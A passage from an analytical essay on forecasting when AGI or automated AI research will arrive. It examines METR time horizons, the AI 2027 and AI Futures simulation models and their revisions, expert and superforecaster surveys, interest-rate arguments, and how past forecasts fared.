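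*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection, that no scale of AI ability has equal steps. Ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but AI scales have no such unit, so whether progress is exponential depends on the scale. The objection is a reason not to use Epoch's index to predict a date for AGI, since nobody knows what score AGI would have. METR's scale is easier to interpret, because an hour of skilled work has a meaning outside the benchmark. But Nguyen and Fithian's result shows that multiplying the hours by the same factor does not necessarily mean the same gain in ability.

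### From the benchmark to AGI

*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI will master these benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace will end, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. Someone who accepts the trend but still expects AGI after 2040 has to defend one of the first two.

No particular horizon amounts to AGI. The guess in the forum post is that six-month horizons would let AI companies do their research about twice as fast, and that broadly human-level AI would soon follow. A working year is another common threshold, chosen mostly because it is a round number. In the table, moving the threshold from one year to five delays the date by only 7 to 16 months, so a forecaster who accepts the exponential trend doesn't need to know the threshold precisely.

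She may need to doubt the exponential trend, however. An AI that could do everything an expert can would have no 50% horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50% on tasks people can do. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite. Todd reports that many people therefore expect the doubling time to shrink. They argue that once an AI has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks, it should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on his post replied that a junior developer who can handle multi-week tasks can't necessarily direct a project of a million lines of code. The reply shows that long projects can require different skills, not just more persistence. AI could still learn those skills faster than people do, so the analogy doesn't settle how the horizon's growth rate will change.

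METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any eight-hour job. The people it times are new to the task, like freelancers or new employees, and someone familiar with a project would often finish sooner. A 2,000-hour horizon would therefore correspond to less than a year of an experienced employee's work. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and a definite test of success. Its researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

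Later tests had similar results. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks. One was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the AI's designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

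Naam tried to measure the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. He compared these with the horizons that benchmarks would imply for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He estimated OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI's horizon on messy work lags its horizon on benchmarks but grows as fast, the gap adds 20 months to the forecast if horizons double every four months, and 35 months if they double every seven. Either delay would be substantial, but neither would move a forecast from 2028 to 2050. METR found some support for a constant lag when it measured other fields and saw similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew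 much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from the benchmarks. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too, but four months at one company is too short a period to establish that trend.

The 80% standard may also exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If 15% were, for example, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents look better by a lower standard. Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, though they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

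The time-horizon measure doesn't work in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found only a weak relation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it, across a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR found the same for video understanding. Where length doesn't predict difficulty, a longer horizon carries little information about which tasks AI can do, so extrapolating it is pointless even if the trend is smooth.

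Companies also train towards what the benchmarks measure. They can do this without copying METR's tasks, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR chose tasks that a computer can check. Part of the trend may therefore be specific to checkable work. This matters less for forecasts of automated AI research, much of which is programming, than for forecasts of the panel's AGI, which has to perform well in almost every non-physical occupation. The difference is visible even in AI research. In the summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor on verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

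Todd responds to worries about training for tests by looking at revenue, which he considers the hardest measure to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Customers evidently find the products useful. But he attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic's growing share of the total, and revenue can also grow because more people use AI for short tasks.

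### What AI did for experienced developers

Watching people work avoids some of these problems. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The best models then had horizons of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so models could have horizons that long without speeding up experts who already knew their code.

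The trial is also the best reason to distrust people's accounts of their own productivity. Todd cites it when he discounts a survey in which Anthropic's researchers reported that a new model had made them four times as productive.

METR repeated the study with newer models, and its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI now probably does speed developers up, but that the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a meaningful measure. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its raw data suggest, since the missing tasks were those where developers expected AI to help most. This relies on the kind of expectation that proved wrong in the first trial. But developers may still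 know which tasks AI helps with most, even if they misjudge how much it helps, so METR is probably right that the raw data understate the speed-up.

### What outsiders can reproduce

METR publishes its analysis code and run results, which let Nguyen and Fithian find the flat stretch and ErnestScribbler test the doubling time. Epoch AI's study also used published data. Anyone who doubts how these trends were derived from test results can therefore repeat the analysis, which makes the trends much closer to scientific evidence than Cotra's weights or a company's account of its own progress.

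Repeating the tests is harder. METR keeps some tasks private, and companies withdraw old models, which is partly why METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The longest tasks, on which recent estimates depend most, have the weakest human data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Better data would be slow to collect, because timing one person on a 2,000-hour task takes a working year, and a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in that time. If METR published every task so that others could rerun the whole measurement, companies could train on them, and later scores would be less informative.

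## Simulation models with judged parameters

A simulation can account for changes in the rate of progress that a straight extrapolation leaves out. Progress may slow if companies run short of chips, electricity or money, and it may accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. The modeller writes equations for how progress depends on these causes and chooses a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity. A computer then draws one value from each range, calculates when the milestone would arrive, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates. The main examples come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its forecasters took some of their ranges from data and chose the rest by judgement.

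### The curve in the AI 2027 model

Kokotajlo and colleagues published a timelines model with their scenario in April 2025. It forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that would help a company as much as having 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two versions started from METR's horizon at 80% success, then about 15 minutes, and calculated when the horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland thought the horizon would need to reach ten years, while another forecaster on the team thought six weeks would be enough.

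In roughly 40% of the runs, the horizon doubled at a steady rate. In roughly another 40%, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so growth was faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

**T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months**

The central values were T = 4.5 and r = 0.9. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. On this curve the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, however short it was in 2025. A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this a central point of a long critique in June 2025. The table shows how many months the formula gives for reaching a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

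| Reduction in each doubling time | Starting from 15 minutes | Starting from 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 73 | 100 |
| 5% | 51 | 61 |
| 10% | 37 | 41 |
| 15% | 28 | 29 |

With a 10% reduction, starting from a horizon sixty times shorter delays the forecast date by only four months. Lowering the required horizon from ten years to six weeks brings the date forward by only about eight months on this curve, compared with 28 months if the doubling time is constant. So the date in these runs depended little on measurements of current AI and heavily on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as exactly known.

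The team had reason to expect some acceleration, since steady doubling never produces an AI that beats people on tasks of every length. But this doesn't imply that the acceleration began at a time horizon of 15 minutes, or that it amounts to 10% per doubling. The data couldn't determine these values either. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One curve's time horizon became infinite by 2030, while the other's was still only a few months.

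The model also allowed for AI speeding up research before the milestone. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was more than 50% faster than in 2022. One of the team's forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% over about the same period.

The AI 2027 forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their timelines model. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the main correction would have moved the median for a superhuman coder about nine months later. The forecasters also agreed that a graph they had circulated didn't represent a typical run of the model. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and defended the model as the "least bad" one available.

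That is a reason to consult the model, but it doesn't show how far to trust it. A forecaster can use the best available model and still think there is a substantial chance it is wrong, as Erdil did with Cotra's. Lifland's parameters gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he too allowed for mistakes he hadn't found, and put his own median in 2030. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

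### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model tracks a leading company's effective computation, the measure of computing power and algorithms that Cotra's forecast also used.

Effective computation determines how good the company's AI is at coding, which includes writing the programs that run experiments, and at research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from the results. Better AI makes research faster, research makes the software more efficient, and more efficient software produces better AI. Two things limit this loop. Experiments need computing power, so faster coding eventually leaves programmers waiting for machines, and new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

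The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The December version estimated its arrival by extrapolating METR's time horizon as effective computation grew, up to a length that each forecaster judged sufficient. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The model also covers TED-AI and superintelligence, but the team calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so its forecasts for TED-AI are less well supported than those for automated research.

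Progress after the Superhuman AI Researcher depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the 2025 model, five doublings take about eight months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, five take about 22 months. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer when better research taste is the only source of improvement. In 38% of the runs, each doubling takes less time than the last. The full simulation also includes growth in computing power, which makes progress faster than these figures suggest.

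With Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model's accelerating case to December 2031 in the new model. About two of the five years came from reducing AI's estimated effect on research before the milestone. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and an error in its code had exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The forecasters attributed about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, to the computing power that experiments need, and to updated parameters. They wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had. This is a respectable reason to change a forecast, but an outsider who followed only the news about AI could not have anticipated the change.

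The new model still depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one parameter, how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter, and that estimates of uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up people's work) would narrow the range.

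### What moved the forecasters in 2026

The forecasters adjusted the model's results. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of possible mistakes and partly because the model didn't represent shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his. The table shows how their medians then changed.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main changes |
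|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | New model, with later dates by judgement |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizon, and a shorter required horizon for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as anchors |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April revision in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had previously assumed that METR's horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tasks and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut removes about 1.6 doublings, so at a steady four months per doubling it alone would bring the milestone forward by about six months.

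Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast through its measured horizon. Using it again to lower the requirement isn't necessarily double counting, because if an AI is more useful than its horizon suggested, that is evidence that coding needs a shorter horizon. But others can't reproduce an impression the way they can a measurement. Another forecaster could have used the same AI, found it less impressive and kept the requirement at three years.

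By August the team had found an alternative to choosing a horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies and extrapolated that instead. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If U is the uplift today, A is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and D is the doubling time in months, the milestone is

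**D × log₂((A − 1)/(U − 1)) months away**

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These imply an Automated Coder in 21 months, or May 2028. The full model gave him an earlier date because it includes the effect of automation in speeding up further progress.

The uplift required is easier to judge than a horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's lower limit was 1.04, from METR's repeated trial with developers, and Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4 in a survey. He also used a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt, which covered research work in general. If the true value were 1.04, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2030 under the same formula. The team also derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from Anthropic's surveys, after adjusting for an unusually strong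 model. With that doubling time and an uplift of 4, the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2027. If employees always exaggerate their gains by the same factor, the surveys would still give the right doubling time but the wrong starting point.

The other new anchor was revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* fitted the leading company's revenue to its score on Epoch's capabilities index and found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then guessed what revenue an Automated Coder would bring. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

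Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be, because the anchors feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about computing power, and he chose the uncertain values for each. The team tried not to look at the results while setting parameters, but acknowledged that their existing views might have influenced their choices. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his parameters.

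The forecasters also remained far apart. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after April 2030. Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070, and Brendan Halstead after January 2050. All three forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible. The team had not made this assumption clear in earlier updates, so it may account for part of the change since December.

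### Keeping the runs that match

The November update used the model differently. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, so by the same arithmetic AI's contribution could be from about 1.2 to 2.4.

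Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in what researchers get done. Suppose half of progress comes from adding computing power, which AI doesn't affect, and half comes from better software. Software would then have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If quadrupling research labour only doubles the pace of software progress, because computing power for experiments is limited, researchers would have to get nearly six times as much done.

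The team kept the existing parameter ranges but used only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The team also made several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only matching runs | February 2027 |
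| Research taste improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks automated | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees | Mid-2028 |

Discarding the runs that don't match is a form of Bayesian updating. It tells a forecaster what to expect if the model is right and the acceleration is 1.7. But even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The surprise is therefore also evidence about whether the model is right, and a forecaster needs both parts of the calculation:

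**P(date | observation) = Σ P(date | observation, model) × P(model | observation)**

The sum covers all the models she considers possible. Filtering one model's runs gives only the first factor for that model.

Suppose she gave the AI Futures Model an 80% chance of being roughly right and gave the other 20% to a rival in which AI speeds up coding early but improves slowly at choosing what to study. The observed acceleration had a 4% chance under the first model and a 20% chance under the rival, so her confidence in the first model falls to 44%. If the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 90% in the first model's runs that match the observation and 20% under the rival, her forecast is 51%. If she had filtered the first model's runs without considering the rival, her forecast would have been 90%.

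Another explanation could move the date the other way, for example that the original model underestimated how quickly AI acquires research taste. Filtering can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can only choose among histories the model already contains. It also makes the forecast depend on unusual combinations of parameters. The forecasters chose their ranges to cover what seemed plausible beforehand, and an error in the extremes that hardly affected the original median could greatly affect the surviving runs.

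In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September 2026, a claim that other evidence can test. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. METR's staff, however, found none of an AI's designs for new evaluations useful. The predicted dates also moved later when the team required a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, because the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most runs that matched November alone.

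Lifland and colleagues recognised that their model had been wrong and considered changes to its parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions about the cause. They could reasonably revise their forecasts before finding the fault, because the acceleration is evidence whatever model one uses. Until they find it, the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. But these extrapolations aren't independent of one another. Two of them rely on what Anthropic reported about its own work, and the extrapolation of research taste is a simplified version of Lifland and colleagues' model.

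### What publication can correct

Critics of the 2025 model objected that nobody could reproduce parameters that came from intuition. A reader can rerun the code and get the same distribution, but can't repeat the reasoning that led Lifland to ten years and his colleague to six weeks. The team replied that any AGI forecast that includes every important factor needs some intuitive estimates. Forecasters who don't publish those estimates still rely on them, and others have less to examine.

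The episode with titotal supports the team's reply. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz argued that people get thoughtful critiques by publishing a wrong answer at length and then improving it. If the team had only had an unpublished hunch about 2027, titotal would have had no equation to run backwards. But publishing the code was not enough to expose its faults quickly. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier attempt to explore the code, in which the writer distrusted the accelerating curve and set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the problems titotal found.

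Publishing a model makes it easier to correct its equations than its judgements. Titotal could show that a formula was inconsistent with a forecaster's own estimate, and the team could fix it, but nobody could show in the same way that Kokotajlo should have been less impressed by Opus 4.6. Other people can still change his number and check whether the conclusion holds, as METR's note did when it found a range from 2028 to 2049. Modellers who publish such tests beside the headline date show how much of the result depends on judgement. One critic wanted forecasters to go further and report the whole range of medians when they had no reason to prefer one. That would be more honest about the inputs, although people who have to act would still need to decide how to weigh the dates.

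It is also hard to know how much the models determined the forecasts. The team wrote the *AI 2027* scenario while building the timelines model, and first set AGI in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median, which he had based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. Later modelling moved his median to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives his median as around 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The simulations did not exist until years later, so they can't be the original reason for his short timelines, though they have since moved his dates by a few years in both directions.

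### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

The scenario included dated predictions for 2025 and 2026, so readers don't have to wait for AGI to test it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of actual progress with the pace the scenario predicted. A pace of 75%, for example, means that nine months of predicted progress took a year. In February they put the overall pace at about 65%, and later data raised this to 75%. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

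| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | OpenAI had reached it by October 2025 |
| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published the predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet, so others can repeat the grading. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged and which forecast curve is used. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66% in February, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph. Naam compared the scenario with work inside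 companies and found a much larger shortfall. At 80% success, the scenario's horizon was 111 times the one he derived from OpenAI's internal data and 114 times the one he derived from Google's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the grade to make a forecast. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, that advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and when they used the AI Futures Model to account for this, the period shifted to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

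The grades are good evidence that the forecasters understood the near-term trends. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, because someone who expected AGI in 2045 could also have predicted OpenAI's revenue correctly. The main disagreement is about what happens once AI does much of the research, and the predictions couldn't test that because AI was doing too little research in 2025.

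By late 2026 there was some evidence on this part of the scenario, but the team's grade for it changed within months. In August, the team judged that AI's contribution to the speed of software research was well behind the scenario, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, it concluded from METR's assessment that this contribution was five months ahead. AI had improved in the meantime, but the team was also using new evidence from inside Anthropic, whereas its earlier estimates had relied on surveys, trials and private opinions.

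## The testimony of experts, forecasters and markets

Readers who can't judge whether an Automated Coder needs a one-year or a three-year time horizon may prefer to ask what well-informed people expect. A person's opinion is evidence if they would probably have held a different one had the facts been different. This is true even for readers who never learn the person's reasons.

### What AI researchers expect

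*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. A smaller survey a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. Grace and colleagues got these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so 2047 is the median of the averaged distribution, not the middle respondent's answer.

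The wording of the question had a large effect. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give the milestone a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 or 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Since respondents were assigned a wording at random, the difference can't come from what they knew about AI. Sarma and colleagues put such effects at ten to fifteen years. This one was larger, and it also exceeded the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift was still real, because even 34 years was less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast.

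The questionnaire may also have contributed to the much larger gap between tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured such a job may well give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the answers to the two questions and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is a better summary of what the researchers believed than either 2047 or 2116.

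They gave yet another answer when asked about their own work. Each estimated how far their area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years.

Survey dates have not moved steadily closer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. In Grace's series, the forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The samples and definitions differ, so the later dates don't prove that anyone became more pessimistic. But a reader who saw only the last two surveys would think opinion had moved in one direction.

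AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the newer 2024 survey wave under a headline that calls advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Even these answers are about two years old, and they predate nearly all the evidence that led Lifland and Kokotajlo to change their forecasts in 2026.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

The expert panel with a median of 2050 is more recent. It is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), for which the Forecasting Research Institute questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In spring 2026 the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. The superforecasters' median was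 2047.

Strictly, the panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most of the panel won't agree until 2040 should answer 2040. This wording ensures that the question can be settled, but it is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported another result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. In fact, the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. These claims differ because if everyone were sure that opinion would split 23 to 77, the chance of a majority for rapid progress would be zero. The institute corrected the report after criticism that seems to have come partly from titotal.

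The experts' near-term answers are hard to reconcile. When the survey opened, METR's longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would have to take between two and a half and three years. The two medians can come from different people, so it's possible that no expert believed both. Still, the panel as a whole either expected a severe slowdown to begin in 2027 or didn't check whether its two answers were consistent. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

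Metaculus has much earlier dates, partly because its question is different. Its forecast is a 50% chance by 2033 of a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer difficult questions in many subjects and solve hard programming problems. A system could do all this and still be unable to run a business, and AI could automate most office work before it could assemble the model car. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the platform's median for its stricter AGI question was 2040 in October 2022.

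The tournament in Hadshar's title is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting in teams and trying to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median date for a system that could pass four tests similar to those on Metaculus was 2060, and the median for the nine AI specialists who answered was 2046. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 21% chance that he would by 2050.

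Their answers didn't fit together well either. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, was 13%. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. They also put the chance of economic growth above 15% in some year at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, though the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070. Most of these people are excellent forecasters, so the most likely explanation is that they had no settled opinion about AGI and formed one each time somebody asked.

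### What interest rates imply

Investors reveal expectations by what they buy, and they lose money if they are wrong. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from low real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer lenders a higher rate. The usual formula is

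**r = ρ + θg**

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ covers impatience and the yearly risk of death, and θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Such high rates would follow only if investors were certain. Suppose they think there is a probability q that, by the time a bond pays out in T years, AI will have made the payment worthless to its owner, through vast wealth or through extinction. They would then pay a fraction q less for the bond, which raises its annual rate by

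**−ln(1 − q)/T**

A milder transformation would raise real interest rates by less. A 20% chance within thirty years adds at most 0.7 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a 50% chance adds at most 2.3. Over ten years, a 50% chance could add almost seven points. The ten-year real rate in the United States was around 2% in 2025, so if the argument works, investors as a group were far from expecting transformation within a decade. That rate is much weaker evidence about a 20% chance over thirty years. The thirty-year real rate rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. If investors' probability of a transformation started at zero, it would have had to reach at least 26% for AI to explain the whole rise. Heavy government borrowing would also push rates up.

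The argument works only if enough investors have thought about AI and can profit from what they believe. Someone who expects transformative AI in ten years can bet against long-term bonds, and she will profit if other investors come round to her view in time. If they don't, she may wait years for a profit, and money may no longer matter when it arrives. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their wages have a reason to save more, which would push rates down even if they expected AGI very soon.

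In a more recent version of the argument, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model with one representative investor, this means that the releases made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. But workers frightened by AI could also cause yields to fall, and a model with a single investor can't represent them. Because it is uncertain whether AI raises or lowers interest rates, their level is poor evidence about timelines. This evidence also doesn't bear directly on automated AI research, which could arrive some years before consumption grows any faster.

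### How earlier forecasts turned out

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected old predictions for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, the largest group put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts and those of predictions that had already failed. We would expect this pattern if people's dates had little to do with the state of the technology. It suggests that an expert's date without supporting reasons is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

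The study doesn't show that today's forecasts are too early. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, such as AGI by 1990, could have failed by then, so every failure in the collection was bound to be a date that was too early. People who publish a date unprompted are also likely to have bolder opinions than their colleagues, whose opinions surveys also include.

Forecasts about particular tests are easier to score, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's near-term questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Experts also did better across four AI benchmarks, giving the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 9% for superforecasters.

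*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Todd included his own forecasts, most of them from August 2025, when he joined LEAP.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
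| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

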